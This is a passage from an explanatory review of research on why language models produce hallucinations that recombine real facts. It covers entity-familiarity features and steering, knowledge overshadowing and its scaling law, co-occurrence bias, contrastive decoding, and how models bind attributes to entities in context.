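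The same cut-off makes unassociated errors easier to detect. Suppose that half of the correct answers lie above the cut-off and the other half have the same divergences as unassociated errors. A detector that measured only divergence would then reach an AUROC of 0.75 on unassociated errors, without any information about truth. So part of the gap between the two columns of the table comes from the cut-off itself. A trained probe could also exploit the cut-off on associated errors, by learning to treat very strong dependence on the subject as a sign of error, so 0.69 might be too high. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers with equal divergences. The experiment still shows that some errors depend heavily on the subject and that common detectors miss many of them. It doesn't establish that errors fall into two natural kinds, since any cut-off would divide a continuous range in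 two.

Blocking a name also removes clues that don't depend on knowing anything about the person. A model that has learned nothing about a man with a Japanese name could still guess that his father's name was Japanese, and it would guess differently without the name. Some associated errors could therefore be guesses from the name alone. But such guesses can't be very common, because associated errors made up only 1% of answers about the least-viewed people, whose names contain the same kind of clue.

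The main objection here is that "unassociated" does not mean "invented". Everybody in the test exists, and although a model could still invent a father or a spouse, it could do that in either group. So Cheang and colleagues in effect compared errors of recall with guesses. Their results suggest that a recombination will be hard to detect if it comes from recall, and much easier to detect if the model was only guessing.

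*Contrastive Projection* (2026) offers more direct evidence about things that don't exist, using Phi-2, a small open model from 2023. It converts hidden states into words by comparing two prompts. The words included specific facts for real entities but only fragments of the name for fictional ones. This fits the idea that a model has nothing to recall when asked about an invented thing. But the model could still answer confidently, and entropy alone did not separate confident recall from confident hallucination. So the high entropy that Cheang and colleagues saw in guesses is not a reliable sign of invention.

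Finally, the test covered only short completions by two small models without chat training. Longer answers might give a detector more evidence. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that some signals of truthfulness depend on information flowing from the question to the answer, while others come from the answer itself. A method that blocks the subject of the question targets the flow from question to answer, so it may reveal little about evidence in the answer.

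### Features that respond to familiar names

Chatbots can also decline to answer, and errors about familiar and unfamiliar subjects could diverge at that step too. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signals behind these refusals in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong.

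They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a *feature*, which is active when it contributes to the sum. One feature in the smaller Gemma model was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan". Another was active on made-up names such as "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Both features responded this way across all four types of entity.

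To see whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers added a large multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states, a technique called *steering*. When they steered with the unknown-entity feature, the chat version of the small Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined a question about a famous player. When they steered with the known-entity feature, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

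Steering with the unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that extract attributes, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. Cheang and colleagues blocked the same route, by which information passes from the name to the end of the sentence. Unfamiliarity might therefore weaken recall as well as encourage refusal, which would help explain why errors about obscure people depend so little on the subject.

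These features do not directly distinguish real things from invented ones. Ferrando and colleagues drew their test entities from Wikidata, so a real entity could still count as unknown. They also found a feature, active on text about undisclosed or uncertain things, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. But the test mixed entities that were familiar to the model with ones that weren't, so part of that score may come from detecting unfamiliarity.

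### How a familiar name can let a wrong detail through

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of features that people can interpret, followed the influence of one feature on another, and tested the result by changing features in the original model. Their account goes roughly like this:

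1. A question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features by default.
2. If the question is about the unknown "Michael Batkin", these features stay active, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Haiku declines to name his sport.
3. If the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features. Haiku answers "Basketball".

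When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport.

This arrangement can fail because a model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy did not write that famous paper, so the answer is a recombination. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors.

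Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and Haiku then had to produce some title. Lindsey and colleagues think it guessed a plausible one from its knowledge that he works on deep learning. If so, the error falls between recall and guessing, because Haiku used something true about Karpathy but may not have associated him with that paper. Cheang and colleagues' method would probably classify the error as associated, since a name from another field should have led to a different title.

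If refusal depends on familiarity, it would tend to stop a model from inventing facts about unfamiliar people but let through false details about famous ones. Those details will often be real things from the same field, so when refusal works well, a higher proportion of a chatbot's errors should be recombinations. Nobody has measured this directly, and one case about Karpathy can't establish it. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change features far more than they vary naturally, and they found their tracing method satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

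### Does the switch work at natural strength?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined whether such large changes are misleading. They first repeated Ferrando and colleagues' steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and the share that Gemma 2 2B declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%. But when they set the unknown-entity feature to a high value it might reach on an ordinary question, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

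They also swapped feature values within 148 matched pairs of questions, each with one question about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma declined the questions about unknown entities 28 percentage points more often. Moving the value of either published feature from one question to the other accounted for 5% to 20% of that difference, and none of the effects was clearly different from zero. The two features therefore track familiarity but explain little of why the model declines.

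Che and Li got better results when they replaced the single feature with a broader signal, the average difference between the hidden states for known and unknown entities. Making an unfamiliar name look familiar, which is the relevant change for recombination, removed 61% of the difference in refusals in Gemma but only 7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Making a familiar name look unfamiliar had the opposite pattern, producing 27% of the difference in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Llama may have other signals of unfamiliarity that sustain the refusal when one of them changes. There is decent evidence that familiarity affects refusals, but a single switch is too simple an explanation.

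A model can clearly register that a name is fake and still answer as if it were real. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in the hidden states that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones, but steering along it barely changed the refusal rate and made fabrication worse. Turning the direction by 15 degrees towards one that controls refusals raised the refusal rate from 13% to 60% on a separate test. The gap between detection and refusal appeared in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and was present before chat training. It may be related to the behavior of GPT-OSS, which usually denied that made-up things existed but readily gave users locations for them.

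### Familiarity is not the same as accuracy

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous people and cities, obscure but real ones, and made-up ones. Most tests don't separate these three groups. A measure of how concentrated the model's internal activity was, taken before it began its answer, distinguished famous names from made-up ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. It distinguished famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so it can't simply be detecting whether something exists.

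The signal was nearly perfect even in the smallest model, but that model's answers were much less accurate. Under a strict standard, an AI judge rated none of its answers about 42 famous athletes fully correct, compared with 19 of the largest model's. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6 and 33. When small models failed, they mostly identified the athlete correctly but added false achievements, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Detecting these errors was much harder than recognising a made-up name, and the results varied widely between models. The best probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but Brzezinka calls that result suggestive, not established.

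The Bielik models also declined only 2 of 2,520 questions about athletes, whether the athlete was famous, obscure or made up. There were almost no refusals for a familiar name to suppress, so the mechanism in Haiku can't be necessary for false details about famous people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested how well a range of models recognise people's names, found the same contrast between models. Some often declined when they did not recognise a name, while others always produced a confident biography. Hardly any models declined questions about the best-known people.

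Outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of closed models, so evidence from larger 2026 models comes from their answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and separately asked about the facts that should rule one candidate out and the other in. A Claude model at its "low" setting got both facts right for 61% of the questions where it chose the wrong candidate. Complete ignorance of both facts accounted for at most 5.5% of errors. Most of these mistakes were therefore not guesses about unfamiliar scientists, but we can't tell from answers alone whether the model reached them by the same process as its correct ones.

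## Why does a well-known fact displace the right one?

A model can give a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one, because the wrong one is more common in its training text. An early version of this idea was about *co-occurrence*, or how often two words appear in the same text. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, compared co-occurrence counts with models' answers about 41 kinds of relation. The models tended to rank words that often appeared with the subject above the correct answer, and larger models still had this *co-occurrence bias*.

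In an example Kang and Choi made up, a model names Hillary as Barack Obama's wife because the two names appear together so often. Hillary Clinton was Obama's secretary of state, so many true sentences contain both names. True statements alone can create the association behind a false one. Zhang, Li and Wu later argued in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that the same bias makes models learn new facts poorly from a small amount of fine-tuning text, because the models mostly pick up which words go together.

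### From true statements to a false answer

Knowledge overshadowing is a more specific version of this idea, for questions that set several conditions. Zhang and colleagues introduced the term in 2024. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The training text links a topic to one kind of answer many times and to another kind only rarely. Few of the famous machine learning researchers it names, for example, are African.
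2. The model learns the common link well and applies it to almost any question on the topic.
3. A user asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. The word "African" should change the model's probabilities a lot, but hardly does.
4. The model names Yoshua Bengio, who fits "machine learning" but not "African".

If A is the common condition and B the rarer one, then p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A) for each possible answer y.

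To compare such errors with training text, the researchers used OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. When they asked it for outstanding male nurses, its list included a soccer player and a woman. In the text, mentions of female nurses outnumbered mentions of male ones by 112,177 to 5,124. For AI scientists, the count was 431 male to 0 female, and OLMo's list of outstanding female AI scientists included two men, Bengio and Yann LeCun. A count of zero is awkward for the theory, because a common fact can only overshadow a rarer one that the model has learned. (OLMo also listed Fei-Fei Li, so it had learned of at least one woman in the field.)

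### Five Dubais and one Istanbul

These were a few chosen prompts, so training sets that the researchers built themselves provide better evidence. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on made-up facts that could not have been in their earlier training data. One group in the location task has six statements about where an event took place. Five have the answer Dubai, including one about the composer Sylvano Bussotti discovering a passion for jazz. The sixth, about the toy maker Majorette moving its headquarters from Paris to London, has the answer Istanbul.

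The answers are arbitrary, so the model can learn them only from the training statements. If it places Majorette's move in Dubai, it has combined two things from the training set in a way that no training statement did. The task has 1,980 statements, made up of ten such groups at each of six ratios, from 2:1 to 100:1.

The researchers measured these errors with a relative hallucination rate:

R = (share of rare questions that get the common answer) / (share of common questions that get the common answer)

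If a model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the Dubai questions and 45% of the Istanbul questions, R is 45/90, or 0.5. Dividing by the 90% corrects for how well the model learned the common fact.

They also trained models on sequences of random tokens, which gave them full control over the data. R rose with the logarithm of three quantities:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

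P is the relative popularity, or the number of common statements for each rare one, so it is 5 in the Dubai group. L is the relative length, which is the length of the question divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the deciding word "singer" is one of seven tokens, so L is 7. A model that fails to account for that word may answer "Kim Jong Un". S is the number of parameters. The other symbols are constants the researchers fitted to their data. Each formula describes the effect of changing one quantity while the other two stay fixed, and no formula combines all three.

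The tests covered P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The formulas' predictions of error rates on fine-tuning tasks in ordinary language were off by 8.0% on average. For a true rate of 50%, that means predicting about 46% or 54%.

Under a logarithmic law, every tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate. The 2024 paper's rates for location questions allow a rough check. The "log line" rows in the table show what the rates would be if they rose logarithmically between the first and last measurements.

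| R in per cent | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, measured | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, log line | 51.2 | 60.4 | 67.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-J-6B, measured | 28.8 | 40.2 | 52.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-J-6B, log line | 28.8 | 47.6 | 61.8 | 76.0 |

Llama follows the line closely, but GPT-J stays well below it and then jumps. The law also can't hold without limit. On random tokens, Llama-2-7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100:1, so no further rise was possible, and the formula gives a negative rate for any P below P_c. Ratios in real text can lie far outside the tested range, and they are hard to count because the same fact can appear in many wordings.

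A single example suggests that the effect of length may show up in ordinary use. Schrödinger's cat is a famous thought experiment in physics about a cat in a box that may be alive or dead. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about a cat that was already dead when it went into the box, the model correctly gave it no chance of being alive. When they put a longer description of the apparatus around the word "dead", GPT-4o answered 50%, which fits the famous version.

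Zhang and colleagues attribute this to over-generalisation, in which the model applies a well-learned pattern too widely. Their 2024 experiments offer some support, because the error rate rose when they increased weight decay, a training setting that favours simpler patterns. They also derived an upper bound on a model's error on the common statements, and it falls as P and L rise. This is consistent with their explanation, but the bound doesn't cover the rare statements, so it can't prove that errors on those increase.

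### Do larger models overshadow more?

According to the formula for S, bigger models should do worse, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, the average rate within the Pythia family of open models rose only from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion. At a ratio of 100:1, the smallest Pythia model did worse than the largest (95.8% against 92.7%). Differences between model families were bigger, but Llama and Pythia differ in more than size.

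How long a model trains may matter more. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random sequences and measured R after every pass through the data. R often came close to 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0%. Larger models started to overshadow sooner but recovered faster.

Huang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the common statements account for most of the model's training error at first, so training mainly improves the model on those. Once it has learned them, the rare statements account for much of the remaining error, and the model learns them too. But developers can't repeat trillions of tokens until a model has learned every rare statement, and recovery took longer with larger datasets. For a 2026 model, more parameters might therefore help while more data hurts,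 and small experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters on real questions. Larger chat models made fewer errors, but the share of errors in which the model had given at least 20% probability to a correct first token rose with model size, from 16% to 47%.

In about four-fifths of these cases, the model started with a correct token and then went wrong. If the answer is Adam Smith, a model that writes "Adam Levine" falls into this group, even if it never gave Smith a high probability. The remaining cases, in which the model chose a different first token, are better evidence that a known answer lost to a wrong one. In the Llama family, they rose from 84 to 170 out of 3,000 questions between the smallest and largest chat models, while total errors fell by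 about a third. The wrong token's probability in these cases rose with size in chat models but stayed near 30% in models without chat training, so Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to chat training, not to size itself.

Some of these errors occur without a dominant fact. In one case, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin its names, such as "Saint", "St" and "C", together had about half of the probability. But "Mos", which began a wrong answer, had 31%, more than any one of those tokens, so the model chose it.

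Errors about details may also make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger proprietary ones. The rate of errors about the entity itself fell from about 55% to 12%, while errors about details fell by only about 25%. The paper attributes the remaining errors to a lack of specific knowledge, so overshadowing may not be the cause.

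Nobody outside the companies can test the law directly on the frontier models of 2026, because the companies disclose neither the training text nor the models' size. Researchers can, however, change a detail in a famous puzzle. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday, which is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. Models did worse on an altered riddle the better they had memorised the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro one of the largest, so the problem doesn't simply grow with each generation.

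All nine models answered without extended reasoning, which probably affected the results. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that performance dropped by an average of over 20% on disguised versions of famous probability problems, and that models that did not reason step by step did worst. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found sharp drops on 149 variants of 25 familiar puzzles, and prompts that asked for structured reasoning only partly closed the gap. This evidence is indirect because it comes from puzzles rather than questions about facts. It suggests that recent models still fall back on a famous answer when they respond immediately, but it doesn't show that the largest models are the worst affected.

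### Tracing a false answer to words in the prompt

Research on overshadowing asks which condition a model neglects. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, instead look for the words in a prompt that bring about the false answer. These words form a *subsequence*, which means that they keep their order but don't have to be next to each other. The association between a subsequence s and an output o is

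Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o is in the output | s is in the input) / P(o is in the output) ]

Suppose "Elton John" appears in 0.1% of a model's answers overall, but in 2% of its answers to prompts that mention *The Lion King*, a film for which he wrote songs. Then Ψ is log 20, or about 3.0. A value of zero would mean that mentioning the film doesn't change how often his name appears.

Sun and colleagues add up the associations for all the subsequences in a prompt. The model gives the false answer when

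Σ Ψ(false answer, s) > Σ Ψ(true answer, s)

In one example, OLMo-7B continues a text about a successful singer who was born in New York, never watched *The Lion King*, and has a name beginning with "El". Elvis Crespo fits this description. Elton John was born in England, but the mention of the film makes his name more likely.

The inequality assumes that the two answers are about equally common overall and that the subsequences act independently. Independence is doubtful because subsequences overlap ("King" is part of "Lion King") and a clue like "New York" may matter only together with "born in".

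To find the trigger for an error, the researchers work as follows:

1. They make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones.
2. For each token in the original prompt, they measure how strongly its presence is associated with the false answer, and keep the 20 best candidates.
3. They extend each candidate by one token, keep the 20 best again, and repeat.

They then place the trigger in new text, some of it gibberish, and count how often the same false answer returns. With triggers half as long as the prompt, the false answer returned 46.5% of the time for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 19.8% when using the best rival method that finished in time. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. In one example, GPT-4o mistook a link to another paper for a link to the well-known paper on Adam, a training algorithm, and still named the Adam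 paper when random text replaced everything in the prompt except parts of the link.

The researchers also searched OLMo's training text for documents that contained a trigger, and measured how many of them also contained the false answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger worked. Together, these results are good evidence that particular words can cause an error and that their influence comes from training, though half a prompt is quite a large trigger. The tests also included software packages and scientific references, for which a model may name something that doesn't exist. A strong association could therefore produce an invention as well as a recombination.

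The same account covers errors without a strong trigger. If the two sums are nearly equal, chance can decide which answer the model gives. Often both sums are close to zero because the model has learned little about the subject, much as in an unassociated hallucination. But two strong associations can also be nearly equal, so a model that has learned a lot about the subject may still answer wrongly.

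### Popular answers can be guesses

A very well-known wrong answer may look like overshadowing when the model was only guessing. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. About 40–70% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were more popular than the right ones, as measured by Wikipedia pages in different languages. About 20–40% appeared with the subject in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did.

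The preference for popular answers was strongest for basketball players, the topic on which the model was least accurate. It repeated the same well-known cities so often that the number of distinct wrong answers was only 13% of the total number of wrong answers. The typical wrong city and the typical right city each appeared with the player in just one article. These errors were probably default guesses rather than false associations with a particular player.

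Popularity doesn't fully explain these errors, because the typical wrong film director was less well known than the right one. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) also found no significant correlation between a subject's popularity and the kind of error in 200 cases. Ni and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models' confidence in wrong answers about films and songs was linked to how often the answer appeared with the subject. This link changed little with model size, from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

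### Reducing the pull of the common answer

If a model neglects a word, deleting that word should barely change its answer. Zhang and colleagues used this idea for a remedy that requires no retraining. They remove words from the question one at a time to find the one that the model seems to neglect, and then score each possible next token y by

score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without the neglected word)

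This is a form of *contrastive decoding*, which chooses an answer by comparing two sets of probabilities. For example, a model asked for an African researcher might give Bengio a probability of 40% and a suitable African researcher 10%. Without the word "African", the probabilities might be 50% and 1%. Bengio's score is then log(40/50), or about −0.2, and the African researcher's is log(10/1), or about 2.3, so the answer changes to the African researcher. In the 2025 version, called CoDA, a token is eligible only if it has at least 1% of the top token's probability. This keeps out nonsense, but it also prevents the method from recovering an answer that falls below that threshold.

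The 2024 version reduced error rates by 11% to 39% in relative terms. On questions about celebrities, for example, Llama-2-13B's error rate fell from 86.1% to 76.4%. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with ordinary decoding and with CoDA.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, CoDA | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a new ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
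| Source texts with a replaced name | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Dates of made-up events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

These are large gains, but both models still failed more than half of the questions in three of the four tests. The tests with proverbs and replaced names measure whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt conflicts with its training, which is different from recalling a rare fact. Llama's scores on five general benchmarks changed little. They fell slightly on two, including from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

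The method is also slow because each word it checks requires another run of the model. It also needs probabilities that closed models may not provide in full. In the same tests, asking the models to reason step by step improved results by at most 10.7 percentage points and made answers about dates slightly worse. These were 2023 models without training for extended reasoning, so reasoning may well help current models more.

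Huang and colleagues found that overshadowing declined when some *attention heads*, the separate units that make up an attention layer, began to focus on the word that set the rare case apart. They removed other connections from a 410-million-parameter Pythia model until such heads had more influence, and the model then gave the right answer in the case they illustrate. But they had to find the right connections separately for each prompt, and they leave a full evaluation to future work.

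Ni and colleagues correct the model's confidence without changing its answer. By accounting for how popular an answer is and how often it appears with the subject, they lowered average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 across six models. The lower confidence can warn a user but doesn't supply the right answer. Their tests didn't separate false associations from guesses, so the improvement may come largely from errors like the basketball players' birthplaces, where the model had little to recall.

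## How do models mix up which detail belongs to which entity in a text?

A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never learned that fact. Missing knowledge can't explain an error when the prompt contains every fact the model needs. If a user lists the contents of eight boxes and asks what is in box 5, and the model answers with the contents of box 4, it has recombined details it just read. Copilot's false claims about Martin Bernklau may be another example.

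To avoid such errors, a model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity, which researchers call *binding*.

### Labels that tie an attribute to its entity

The classic account comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, who mostly studied a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and then asked where Bob lives. According to their account, the model does the following:

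1. It assigns one label to the first pair (Alice and France) and another to the second (Bob and Thailand). The labels don't depend on which names and countries are in the pairs.
2. It adds each pair's label to the hidden states of both its members.
3. When a question mentions Bob, it looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

If *k* is the number of the pair, the hidden states are

state of entity *e* = f_E(*e*) + b_E(*k*)

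state of attribute *a* = f_A(*a*) + b_A(*k*)

The f terms represent the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand", and the b terms are the labels, called *binding ID vectors*.

If the model simply adds the labels, addition and subtraction should be enough to swap them. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the two labels, added it to the state for "France" and subtracted it from the state for "Thailand". The model then placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the labels on the names, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

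The researchers could therefore produce recombinations at will without changing a word of the prompt. This is strong evidence that the labels determine the answer, but it doesn't show that ordinary errors come from faulty labels. Another experiment, on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, suggests that such errors could arise when labels are too similar. When the researchers gave two pairs labels that were close together, accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance when choosing between two people.

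The swaps worked better in larger models. Labels from one task often worked in another, although models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar task and found that a network without attention learned labels like these as well as a transformer did. Varied training data mattered much more than the architecture. Swapping the labels changed the answer 100% of the time when any token could fill any role in the training data, but only 44% of the time when each token always filled the same role. Predictable data probably lets a network rely on fixed associations instead of learning to bind.

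### Why a long list produces a neighbour's answer

Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the models combine three ways of looking up an answer in a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea".

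- **Positional.** For a question about Tim, the model works out that he is in the fourth clause and retrieves the drink or food from the fourth clause.
- **Lexical.** The model looks for the clause that contains the word "Tim" and retrieves what goes with it.
- **Reflexive.** The model follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer. This helps with a question like "Who loves tea?" Because the model reads from left to right, it had not yet seen "tea" when it processed "Tim", so the state for "Tim" can't include that information.

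Position, name and pointer normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers wrote a second prompt with the list "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and a question about Ann. They copied the hidden state from the end of this prompt into a run on the original list, where the question was about Tim. If the copied state carries a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second clause of the original list. If it carries the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", from Ann's clause in that list. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

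Position almost completely determined the answer near the beginning and end of a 20-item list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the indicated position, as if the model had located the position only approximately.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this with a formula for the score of the answer in clause *i*:

score(*i*) = w_pos · N(*i* | *p*, σ²) + w_lex · [*i* = *l*] + w_ref · [*i* = *r*]

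Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the clauses indicated by position, by the name and by the pointer. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, and its width σ is larger in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The w terms are weights fitted to the data.

The width of the curve explains why neighbours get mixed up. Suppose the right answer is in clause 10. If σ is 0.5, the position signal at clauses 9 and 11 is only 14% as strong as at clause 10, so the model can easily tell them apart. If σ is 3, the signal at clauses 9 and 11 is 95% as strong, and the model depends on the name or the pointer to pick the right clause. If those signals are also weak, a small disturbance can make it give a neighbour's attribute.

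The formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, and one that combined an exact position with the other two signals scored 0.85. When the researchers put up to 10,000 tokens of filler into the list, the lexical signal weakened and the position signal became more blurred. This could help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

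But these experiments made the three signals conflict, which they don't normally do. The results show how a model could choose a neighbouring entity's attribute, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found a similar pattern in the hidden state at the end of a question. Zhou measured how this state changes, on average, when the question moves from one fact in a list to another. When Zhou added that change while a model answered a question about a new list of four facts, the model often answered from the corresponding place in the new list. This happened in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma 3 4B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random changes almost never had this effect.

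The models track the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. For questions about such texts, at least 96% of the hidden states were closer to the pattern for the fact's position than to the pattern for the name's position. This seems to conflict with an earlier result of Feng and Steinhardt, who changed the models' position information for names and countries and saw little effect. Both results can be true if a model uses the order of the facts to choose labels as it reads, and later looks up the labels instead of the positions.

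Zhou calls the state for each place in the list an *address*. The first address is the easiest to reach, while later ones crowd together. Suppose a model reads the fact at the nearest address, and random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction disturbs its state. If *d* is the distance from the right address to its nearest neighbour and there are *n* facts, then

Q(*d*/2σ) ≤ probability of an error ≤ (*n* − 1) · Q(*d*/2σ)

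where Q(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. For four facts and a distance of 4σ, the probability is between 2% and 7%. If the distance halves to 2σ, the probability is between 16% and 48%. Zhou derives these limits for a steered model, but the same argument applies to an ordinary question. Real noise may not be this simple, so the numbers are best taken as an illustration of how quickly crowding could cause errors.

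### How many pairs a model can keep apart

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested 30 open models with up to 12 billion parameters to measure how many pairs each could handle. They defined a model's capacity as the number of pairs at which its accuracy falls halfway from its single-pair score to chance. One model couldn't handle even a single pair. The others had capacities from 3 to 24, the most the test allowed. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for those trained with newer ones.

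Larger models did not always have a higher capacity. Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 models rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion to at least 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. In a more precise test of models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised its capacity by about 77%.

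This measure of capacity is generous. If a model gets 95% of single pairs right and chance is 4%, it reaches capacity when its accuracy falls to about 50%. It will start to mix up pairs well before that.

Binding is harder when the facts change partway through a text. Suppose box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, and then somebody swaps their contents. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) proposes that models keep the original pairs and apply the swap when asked a question, rather than updating their record of the boxes after the swap. If this is right, a model that failed to apply the swap would still place the rabbit in box R, recombining a real object with an outdated location.

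A change to one entity can also affect what a model says about others. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), telling Gemma models that somebody had removed an object from one box also made them less likely to name objects in other boxes. The effect spread across nearby positions, much like the blurred signal in long lists, but largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

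### Two entities on one word

This assumes that each entity has its own place in the text. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined what happens when two entities have to share one in *Slot Machines*. They gave Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read the characters' traits from the hidden states at the full stops.

At each full stop, the probes could read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's fairly well. Information about earlier characters was much weaker, except for the first character. The model stored the current and previous traits in different directions of its hidden state, which the researchers call *slots*.

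The model uses the two slots differently. The researchers replaced the information about a character in the hidden states for the next character's sentence. This affected the model's answer when they asked who came after Alice, but not when they asked for the tall character's name. The previous-character slot contained the information to answer the second question, but the model took the answer from the tall character's own sentence.

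This becomes a problem when two facts end on the same word. Consider:

"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

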